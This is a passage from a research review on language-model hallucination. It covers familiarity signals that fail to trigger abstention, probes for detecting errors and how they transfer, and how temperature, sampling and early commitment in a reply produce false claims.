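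Distance from the training data could also still explain why the model keeps to its default "can't answer" response when it sees an unknown name. In Haiku, this happens largely because the name fails to activate the features that would override the default. The image networks behaved similarly, with outputs that drifted towards a constant as the pictures became less familiar. The difference is that Haiku's default is to abstain, so distance alone would make it more cautious.

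If a gate controls fabrication, models should invent answers most often when a name is just familiar enough to open the gate but they lack the particular fact. For example, Haiku credits a well-known AI researcher with someone else's paper. This would explain why models in *HalluHard* abstained more often on made-up subjects than on real but obscure ones. In *PhantomBench*, models treated made-up and obscure subjects much alike, which is also compatible with a gate if a few mentions in the training data aren't enough to open it.

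## Recognition without knowledge

A familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the fact. A model can also fabricate an answer when its activations clearly mark a name as unfamiliar, if training hasn't connected that signal to abstaining. Researchers have found examples of both failures. Fixing the first requires a more accurate signal, whereas fixing the second requires getting the model to abstain in response to the signal it already has.

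### A familiar name taken for a known answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper written by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their own team, Haiku replied that it could not confidently name one.

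Haiku abstained when asked about Batson in much the same way as it had for the unknown Michael Batkin, and none of the "known answer" features were active. In the Karpathy conversation, several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they suppressed the features that promote abstention.

To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the "known answer" and "known entity" features in the Karpathy conversation. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" features then became more active, and with enough weakening Haiku abstained. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batson conversation, Haiku hallucinated instead of abstaining.

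The wrong title was a sensible guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is one of the best known in that field, but the model should not have guessed at all. Lindsey and colleagues think the model recognized his name and wrongly treated that as a sign that it could name one of his papers.

The out-of-distribution explanation makes the wrong prediction here if we measure distance from the training data by subject. Far more text mentions Karpathy than Batson, yet Haiku made up an answer about Karpathy and abstained about Batson. Kandpal and colleagues predicted accuracy better by counting documents that mention both the subject and a correct answer, but that measure probably wouldn't correct the prediction, since many web pages must list Karpathy's papers.

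However, this is only one pair of questions, and Lindsey and colleagues don't report whether Haiku could name one of Karpathy's papers if asked another way. If it could, the error was a slip and not a fabrication in the sense used here.

### Confident biographies of invented people

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, July 2026) found the opposite failure in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. It tested four of the models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 well-known names, such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz". The question, in Polish, was "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence", or "What is" for cities.

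Brzezinka took all measurements at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. One of them rests on the idea that recognising a name concentrates activity in fewer neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of a layer's activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²,

and the concentration is Σ pᵢ². If ten neurons share the activity equally, the concentration is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, and if one neuron accounts for all of it, the concentration is 1. A related measure uses the entropy of the shares. Neither needs any training on labelled examples, apart from choosing which layer to read.

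The better of these two measures separated well-known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model and group. A trained probe reached 0.99 to 1.00. Because the best of many layers can score well by chance, Brzezinka also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection thousands of times. Shuffled labels rarely gave an AUROC above about 0.74.

A signal like this might partly reflect how odd the invented names look. In the tests on athletes, the untrained measures also separated obscure names from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably knew almost nothing about either. But the measures separated well-known athletes from obscure ones, all of them real, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00, so most of the signal seems to be familiarity.

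The models almost never acted on it. Brzezinka sampled five answers about each athlete from each model, 2,520 in all, and had another language model classify them. Two were abstentions, both from the largest model, and one was hedged. The rest were direct assertions, including descriptions of the careers of athletes who don't exist.

Knowledge also depended more on model size than recognition did. The smallest model recognised well-known athletes almost perfectly, but there was no athlete among the 42 about whom it answered correctly in all five attempts. The three larger models did so for 2, 10 and 19 athletes. A more lenient judge, which accepted harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised the four counts to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified a person correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never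 won.

Part of the lack of abstention may come from the instruction to answer in one sentence, which leaves little room for doubt. Brzezinka didn't test a version that invited the models to admit uncertainty, although such an invitation had a large effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because a Google model of similar size often abstained on the same questions:

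| Model | AUROC of probe, well-known against invented names | Invented athletes on which it abstained | Obscure athletes | Well-known athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 1.00 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.91 | 24 of 42 | 28 of 42 | 7 of 42 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (smaller) | 0.85 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 42 |

The table counts an athlete only if the model abstained in all five attempts. Gemma 4 12B had a weaker familiarity signal than Bielik, so the strength of the signal can't explain why only Gemma abstained. Gemma also abstained about as often on obscure athletes as on invented ones, much as models did in *PhantomBench*.

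Gemma's seven abstentions on well-known athletes may have been reasonable, because the athletes are famous mainly in Poland. The strict judge passed all five of Gemma's answers for only seven well-known athletes. Even that count may be too high, because in later work a similar judge marked about 88% of Gemma's abstentions as correct.

### Familiarity by degrees

In the companion study on familiarity and steering, Brzezinka used a wider range of names. The set had 1,200 real Polish names, divided into ten levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. The study covered twelve models from four families. Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most popular names from invented ones, then checked whether its score rose with popularity among all the real names.

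In Bielik 11B, the probe's scores tracked the popularity of names, with a rank correlation of 0.57. The correlation was 0.11 in Qwen3 14B and 0.09 in Gemma 4 12B. The probes for these two models separated real names from invented ones but barely distinguished popular names from obscure ones. Further pretraining on Polish text, which produced the PLLuM models, raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in a 12-billion-parameter model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in an 8-billion-parameter one. More exposure to Polish text therefore seems to make models better at distinguishing common Polish names from rare ones.

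Bielik 11B, PLLuM 12B and Qwen3 14B each gave 1,600 answers about a subset of these names without abstaining once. Bielik's answers were correct about 6% of the time for the least popular tenth of real names, compared with 68% for the most popular tenth. Gemma 4 12B, whose signal was the least graded of the four, abstained in 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones.

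How often Gemma abstained also depended on the topic. It abstained in 52% to 64% of answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of answers about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a policy of caution about biographies, added to the familiarity signal. Cities may also be safer to guess about, since a guess such as "a village in Poland" would often be true.

Among well-known athletes, those on which Gemma abstained were mostly the ones its activations marked as less familiar, with an AUROC of 0.96. Gemma's response to steering along the familiarity direction supports a causal link between this signal and abstention, but Brzezinka hasn't tested whether steering could make Bielik, Qwen3 or PLLuM abstain.

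These comparisons don't show which part of Gemma's training made the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. But they fit the fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues, where a model's response to unfamiliar questions depended on its training. A measure of familiarity is therefore not enough to predict fabrication without knowing how the particular model responds to unfamiliar names.

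### Abstentions that follow a different cue

A model may also abstain for reasons that have little to do with familiarity. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about recent events named a year. The model abstained 147 times, always on questions about recent events. It answered all 153 questions about obscure facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner.

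The recent date seems to have triggered these abstentions, perhaps because post-training taught the model that it can't know about recent events. A benchmark made up of easy questions and questions about recent events could have made this model look aware of its own ignorance.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside models for the reason that signs of an unanswerable question don't lead to abstention. Their measure compares two possible first tokens of the reply:

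margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention.

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin agreed with the full reply in 97.6% of cases. The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and used questions with no definite answer, questions about passages that lacked the necessary information, and questions that needed a missing document.

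The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to individual attention heads and feedforward layers, about 5% of which mattered in a typical model. Components that pushed the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that pushed it towards abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome.

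The two groups of components also responded differently to amplification. A tenfold increase in the output of the components that favoured answering nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but even a thousandfold increase in the output of those that favoured abstaining left most of the unwarranted answers unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control and not of knowledge. The 27% figure doesn't prove this by itself, because a score with an AUROC of 0.81 will put some questions on the wrong side of any threshold. Their better evidence is a small classifier that reads the activations of the same components. Its decisions about when to answer were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the sign of the margin, so the components contained useful information that the margin had lost. However, no one could answer most of these questions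 from the material supplied. For a model, recognising this is a different task from recognising that it never learned a stranger's birthday.

### Recall and truth

In the Karpathy case, the familiarity features were active although the answer was false. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such signals generally work this way, because a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and recall can produce a falsehood. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", a false answer that comes from recall because so much text links him to that city. It may complete the same sentence about an unknown Brenda Johnston with "Portland", which is also false but does not come from recall, since the city has no particular link to her.

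To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model complete 12,293 factual statements. They then blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities for the next word changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

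They then tested how well five scores could separate each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROC values for Llama were:

| Score | Unassociated hallucinations | Associated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
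| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last row matters for the out-of-distribution explanation because popularity predicted unassociated hallucinations well but did not predict associated ones. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. Among the most popular, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated hallucinations made up nearly three in ten of the errors about these subjects.

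The definition creates some of the similarity between associated hallucinations and correct answers, because it selects errors that depend heavily on the name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but point out that disrupting the activations at the name or the last token also affected associated hallucinations and correct answers in similar ways. The claim that internal states don't reflect truth is still a little too strong, since the best probe reached 0.69 on associated hallucinations, well above chance.

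The Bielik experiments gave a similar result. Brzezinka tried to separate well-known athletes the model described correctly from well-known athletes it made errors about. In the eight comparisons with at least eight athletes in each group, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93. That is much less consistent than its near-perfect recognition of names, although with only 42 athletes the test could easily miss a real signal or find a false one.

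The distinction also affects what fine-tuning can achieve. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to abstain on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones, about the same as the 29.5% for questions it had previously got right. Training it on associated hallucinations instead raised abstention on new ones to only 33%.

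Most fabrications about strangers probably belong in the unassociated group, since the model has no facts about them to recall. Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could have given the right answer in another context, so some errors in the associated group may be slips on facts it had learned.

### Confident errors on known facts

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *HACK*. They put each trivia or search question to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right, which happened for about 66% of the trivia questions and 32% of the search questions. For most of the rest, all six answers were wrong.

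They then asked about the known facts again with different introductions. Some told the model to be truthful, some imitated a hesitant person, and some resembled ordinary requests. Another contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. The models got 4% to 14% of the known facts wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B had answered that the national animal of Greenland is the polar bear, but it answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

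The models got 3.7% to 5.2% of known trivia facts wrong with the ordinary requests, and 4.2% to 6.4% wrong with the misspelled story about Alice and Bob. Distribution shift in the prompt may therefore add some errors, but most of them occurred without it. Part of the difference from the original answers may come from the format, because the knowledge test showed the model three sample questions with answers and the later prompts showed only one.

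The researchers used steering to check whether the models knew these facts. They took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the model's activations during a run. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known trivia facts, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This result makes sense because steering supplies no facts, so it should help more where the model already has the answer.

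Measures of uncertainty often miss these errors. Simhi and colleagues chose the certainty threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, and 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were above it. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions made this worse. A Mistral base model gave the first token of its answer a probability of at least 0.5 in about 20% of such errors, while the instruction-tuned version gave it at least 0.9 in about 20%. A model with 27 billion parameters was no better in this respect than one with 9 billion.

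These confident errors also tend to recur. Llama's confident errors on trivia under two different introductions overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size, so they are not just noise from the wording.

These errors are slips rather than fabrications, but they still matter for testing the explanations, because neither the singleton theorem nor a signal for unfamiliar names explains why a model gets a fact wrong after getting it right six times.

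### Probes on new data

Probes often score very well on data like their training examples. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested one of the simplest kinds of classifier on three models and three datasets of matched pairs, and reached an AUROC of 0.95. Almost all of the signal was a difference between the two groups' average activations. When they removed the direction of that difference from the activations, detection fell to chance.

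A probe is itself a trained model, so it can fail under distribution shift even if the language model's own errors have another cause. Some detectors don't read the activations of the model that wrote the answer. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, had a separate small model read a source text and an answer, and used its activations to judge whether the source supported the answer. The table compares their results with those of three probes that read the answering model itself:

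| Study | What the probe detects | AUROC on the kind of data used in training | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brzezinka | Familiar names, in Bielik | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Brzezinka | Familiar names, in Gemma 4 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.74–0.77 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Wrong answers, in Gemma 3 4B | 0.70–0.97 | Above 0.5 in all six tests |
| Singh and colleagues | Answers that a source text doesn't support | 0.78–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 |

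The first two rows give averages for probes tested on names of another type, such as a probe trained on athletes and tested on musicians. The familiarity probes in Bielik transferred best. Their worst results involved cities. In one model, a probe trained on cities separated well-known from invented athletes at only 0.64. The questions about cities began with "What is" instead of "Who is", so Brzezinka repeated part of the test with the same wording for cities and writers. A probe trained on writers then worked almost perfectly on cities, but a probe trained on cities was still weaker on writers, at 0.82 to 0.98. Changing one word in the question had evidently made a probe meant to detect familiarity less accurate.

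Singh and colleagues also traced much of their drop to the length of the source texts, which they had cut to 1,200 characters in training but which averaged about 3,000 in the new test. Depending on the model, six to nine of their signals reversed direction, so a value that had suggested a false answer in training suggested a true one in the new test.

Probes for truth generally transfer less well than probes for familiarity. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that simple probes trained on one task usually failed on others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that no method transferred consistently, and suggested that detectors rely on cues specific to a dataset. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tested transfer between ten datasets and concluded that models represent truthfulness in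 many "skill-specific" ways, with no universal one.

The failure to transfer is usually partial. In *CHORD* (2026), ordinary detectors trained on six benchmarks and tested on a seventh had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, and a method designed for transfer reached 0.78. All six transfers tested by Cavus and colleagues were above chance, even though the probes for biomedical and search questions had no neurons in common. Simhi and colleagues' probes for errors on known facts lost less than five percentage points when the introduction to the question changed. They read the activations at the end of the answer, when these may contain more information about the error than before the model began writing.

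Other experiments cast doubt on whether successful probes detect a model's knowledge. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes on the activations of one model and ran that model on text generated by another. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for the model's own text. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the size of the detecting model mattered more than whether it had generated the answer. A probe that never sees the generating model's activations can't be detecting an internal signal of that model's knowledge. It may instead detect that a subject is obscure or that a claim is implausible, which would often be enough to spot an error.

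Classifiers can also predict a lot about a model's response from the question alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared probes of the models' activations with classifiers that had only the wording, subject and expected difficulty of each question. The activations added at most about three percentage points of accuracy, within the margin of error, when predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would answer correctly. They added 7.4 points when predicting whether it would abstain or give a wrong answer, and 16.3 points for the same prediction in Gemma 2 2B.

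On balanced sets of trivia questions, Llama 3.2 3B's activations improved predictions of whether its answers were correct by 21 to 25 points over the question alone. A Llama probe trained on one of three datasets kept about 81% of its advantage over simple guessing when tested on the others, while the probes for Qwen and Gemma lost most of theirs. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had answered confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. That stage may have strengthened the signal in Llama's activations, but testing this would require training the same model with and without it.

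## Decoding and the model's own earlier words

Even if a model gives "I don't know" more probability than any single invented answer, the decoder may still output an invented one. A random draw can pick a wrong answer when the model gives the right one more probability. The first few words of a reply can also commit the model to an answer it would not otherwise give. Removing randomness should prevent errors caused by unlucky draws, but not those caused by early commitment.

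### From probabilities to text

At each step, the model gives every token i a score zᵢ, and the decoder converts the scores into probabilities. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which τ is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1, these are the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. Low temperatures therefore favour the most likely tokens, and as τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

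Suppose a model, when asked for a stranger's birthday, assigns "I don't know" a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 365 dates. "I don't know" is then about 40 times as likely as any one date. But a decoder that sampled whole replies at a temperature of 1 would output a date nine times out of ten, and almost every date would be wrong. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would hardly help, because it would keep about 325 of the dates.

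Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. "I don't know" then has a weight of 0.1² = 0.01, and all the dates together have 365 × (0.9/365)² ≈ 0.0022, so the model would abstain 82% of the time.

Real decoders choose one token at a time, however, and this can weaken or even reverse the effect. If every dated reply starts with the month, the first token is a choice between "I" at 10% and twelve months at about 7.5% each. If every dated reply starts with "The", as in "The birthday is 3 July", then "The" has a probability of 90%. The chance of an abstention in each case is:

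| Temperature | Decoder picks a whole reply | Dated replies start with the month | Dated replies all start with "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 13% | 1% |
| 0.25 | Over 99.9% | 21% | 0.02% |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% |

In the last column, a lower temperature makes fabrication more likely, because the dates' combined probability is higher than that of "I". Greedy decoding always produces a date there, although "I don't know" is the most likely complete reply. These numbers are invented, but they show why developers can't rely on a low temperature to make a model abstain.

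### Temperature and factual errors

In early experiments, random sampling added many factual errors. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had base models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters continue factual sentences. They measured the share of names and similar items in the output that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. With nucleus sampling, this share was 64% for the smallest model and 33% for the largest. Greedy decoding lowered these shares to 49% and 21%.

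When a model generates text by sampling, a single unlucky draw can make a sentence false, for example by giving Barack Obama's birth year as 1962 instead of 1961. But greedy decoding tended to produce text that got stuck repeating itself, so greedy and sampled outputs aren't fully comparable.

Lee and colleagues reasoned that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't be false, but "a Lutheran minister" can. They therefore designed a version of nucleus sampling in which p shrinks as each sentence goes on:

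p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

In this formula, t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the lowest value p can reach. When p starts at 0.9, with λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, p falls to 0.59 by the fifth token and reaches its minimum at the twelfth. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this lowered the error share from 52% to 42%. Greedy decoding had a similar error share, 40%, but produced much more repetition.

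Some fabrications remained under greedy decoding. The largest model still generated the claims that Gayle Forman wrote the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* (Nicholas Sparks did) and that Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister. Sampling noise can't explain either error, because greedy decoding involves no random draws.

In newer models, temperature often makes little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four recent open models, using 1,094 questions about little-known facts. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. For Qwen3.6-35B, it was 15.8% at a temperature of 0 and 16.0% at 1.

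*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of them. With shorter documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, though a few models varied by 7 to 9. The gap between the best and worst models was more than 70 points.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found a much larger effect. Accuracy fell in every model as the temperature rose, and small models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But the test used only questions that the models had first answered correctly. Random sampling could only lower accuracy on these questions, and it should do the most harm there because the model already prefers the right answer. The resulting errors are mostly slips on known facts rather than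 fabrications.

When a model lacks a fact, greedy decoding makes its answer repeatable but no more likely to be right. If 365 dates have nearly equal probabilities, for example, greedy decoding picks whichever is slightly more probable than the rest and returns it every time.

### What repeated samples reveal

Sampling several answers to the same question can expose a guess that greedy decoding would hide. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define confabulations as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

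Their method samples ten answers and groups those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The score is the entropy over the groups,

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the probability of group C. If all ten answers mean the same, the score is 0. Two equally likely groups give 0.69, and ten give 2.30.

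Semantic entropy separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. It can raise false alarms. When one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted these as disagreement.

The uncertainty is present in the model's probabilities before the decoder draws a token, and sampling makes it visible. Disagreement between samples therefore doesn't mean that sampling caused the error.

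Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared each greedy answer with 15 sampled ones and called an error self-consistent if all 16 meant the same. They then tested how well detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers, using four models and two sets of questions. The AUROC ranges were:

| Detector | Errors that varied between samples | Self-consistent errors |
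|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same probe plus one on another model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The poor result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from its definition, since answers that all mean the same thing have zero entropy. The drop for probes doesn't follow from a definition, and it suggests that self-consistent errors also look more like correct answers inside the model.

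Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend holds, semantic entropy will catch a shrinking share of errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave identical wording in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on one dataset. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), raising the temperature made answers more varied but did not consistently improve detection.

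Widespread misconceptions in the training text could cause some self-consistent errors, but they probably don't explain most of them. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The overlap may be low partly because the larger model knows more.

### Early words that commit the model

A reply that starts with "The birthday is" can continue with little other than a date. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested how much this kind of commitment leads to further false claims. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions of three kinds: whether a number is prime, whether a list of flights connects two cities, and whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college.

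ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before giving any reasoning. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. They then justified their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims this way, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

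These percentages may be too high as measures of knowledge. The follow-up questions covered only false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well without checking the claims.

The main experiment used greedy decoding, so random sampling didn't cause the errors. Raising the temperature to 0.9 left both models' error rates within two percentage points of the original. Asking the models to think step by step helped much more, cutting GPT-4's error rate to 4%. Of the 58 errors that remained, 55 still contained a false claim that GPT-4 could separately identify as false.

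The model could recognise most of these false claims as false, so they aren't fabrications in the sense used here. But they show that a wrong first word can lead to a specific, plausible falsehood even when the model has the relevant knowledge. The same may happen when the model doesn't know the answer. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the model's preference at the first token almost always matched whether it went on to answer or abstain.

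Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long answers from newer open models with reasoning mode switched off. Another language model checked each claim against the web. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio of these two probabilities rose with model size, from 1.08 to 1.71. In the 8-billion-parameter model, about 29% of the claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies roughly 50% after an unsupported one. The effect persisted under greedy decoding.

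The larger models were still more accurate overall. On one set of prompts, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest, which has 32 billion parameters.

Neighbouring claims might also fail together because they concern the same obscure part of a topic. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. He also intervened at points where a model's probabilities differed sharply from those of a stronger model, reducing the spread of the differences while keeping their average the same. This lowered the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74% in six models. Changing only the words between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the follow-on errors.

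These results support a causal role for the intervening words. But they don't show that knowledge was irrelevant, because the adjustment relied on the stronger model's probabilities, which carry information about which words are likely to be true.

Snowballing also makes semantic entropy less useful for detecting fabrications. In the same Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on follow-on fabrications than on the first fabrication in a series, and follow-on fabrications were nearly four times as common as first ones.

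### Reasoning models and errors in the context

Reasoning before answering avoids committing to a "Yes" or "No" in the first word, but the model still has to continue from its own reasoning. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems to two small Qwen3 models, one of them a reasoning model. When an answer was wrong, a larger model located the faulty step and, if it contained a factual error, rewrote the fact as a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases. The reasoning model had fewer gaps in knowledge but still made many of these context-dependent errors. The problems came from a dataset that the researchers also used for mathematical training, so the 70% figure would probably be lower for questions about strangers' birthdays.

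*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied long tasks in which models saw their own earlier mistakes. Telling a model to check itself didn't fully solve the problem. Showing it only its most recent turns improved performance significantly, and reasoning helped more. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), errors in the history caused further errors in Qwen3 models of every size tested, and switching on reasoning removed the effect. The task was to look up numbers and keep a running total, so a model that reasoned could recompute each step, which isn't possible for a fact it never learned, such as a birthday.

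False text can lower a model's accuracy even when the model didn't write it. *PHRBench* (2026) added a true or a false statement to 460 questions about science and programming and tested 18 models. False statements lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and by 16.9 points in GPT-5.2. Models seldom both corrected the false statement and reached the right answer.

### Exposure bias and distribution shift

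Zhang and colleagues think snowballing probably results from exposure bias, the mismatch between the text a model learned to continue and its own output. According to *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), this mismatch is likely to make the model rely too much on having a perfect context and accumulate errors quickly.

Exposure bias is by definition a form of distribution shift, but the shift is in the reply, and the question can be ordinary. Shifts in the input and in the reply can reinforce each other, as they did in the translation systems that Wang and Sennrich tested on unfamiliar subjects.

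It is less clear that snowballing depends on this shift. After "No, 9677 is not prime, because it equals", ordinary text would almost always continue with two factors. A model that supplies them is following a common pattern, even though the result here is false. In *PHRBench*, text supplied in the prompt also misled the models, which suggests that snowballing may not require the shift.

If a model's own false claim made its context unlike its training data, we might expect its uncertainty to stay high afterwards. Chakrabarti found that uncertainty rose at the first unsupported claim but fell by half within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. This is only suggestive, because networks can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. A better test would measure how unusual the model's own text is compared with its training data and check whether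 more unusual text leads to more errors.

For now, snowballing is best treated as a separate mechanism that distribution shift can trigger or worsen. It explains how one wrong word leads to others, but not why the model lacked the right answer to begin with.

Beam search could in principle avoid a bad opening, because it keeps several partial replies at once and finally picks the most probable complete one. Keeping just two partial replies would recover "I don't know" in the invented example, because each finished date has a probability of only 0.25%. Zhang and colleagues suggested beam search as a remedy for snowballing but couldn't test it through OpenAI's interface. In translation, Wang and Sennrich found that beam search increased one system's hallucination rate on unfamiliar text, from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50.

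### Decoding methods and abstention

Several decoding methods aim to make answers more factual without further training. A well-known one is DoLa, which compares the model's final layer with an earlier layer. As *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it first removes tokens that the final layer considers implausible and then scores the rest by

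log(probability at the final layer / probability at the earlier layer).

Suppose the final layer gives both "Florence" and "Rome" a probability of 40%, while the earlier layer gave "Florence" 10% and "Rome" 40%. DoLa would favour "Florence" because its probability has grown fourfold. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes the method as encouraging words in which the model has higher confidence. The method may correct an answer, but its formula does not favour abstaining when every answer is a guess.

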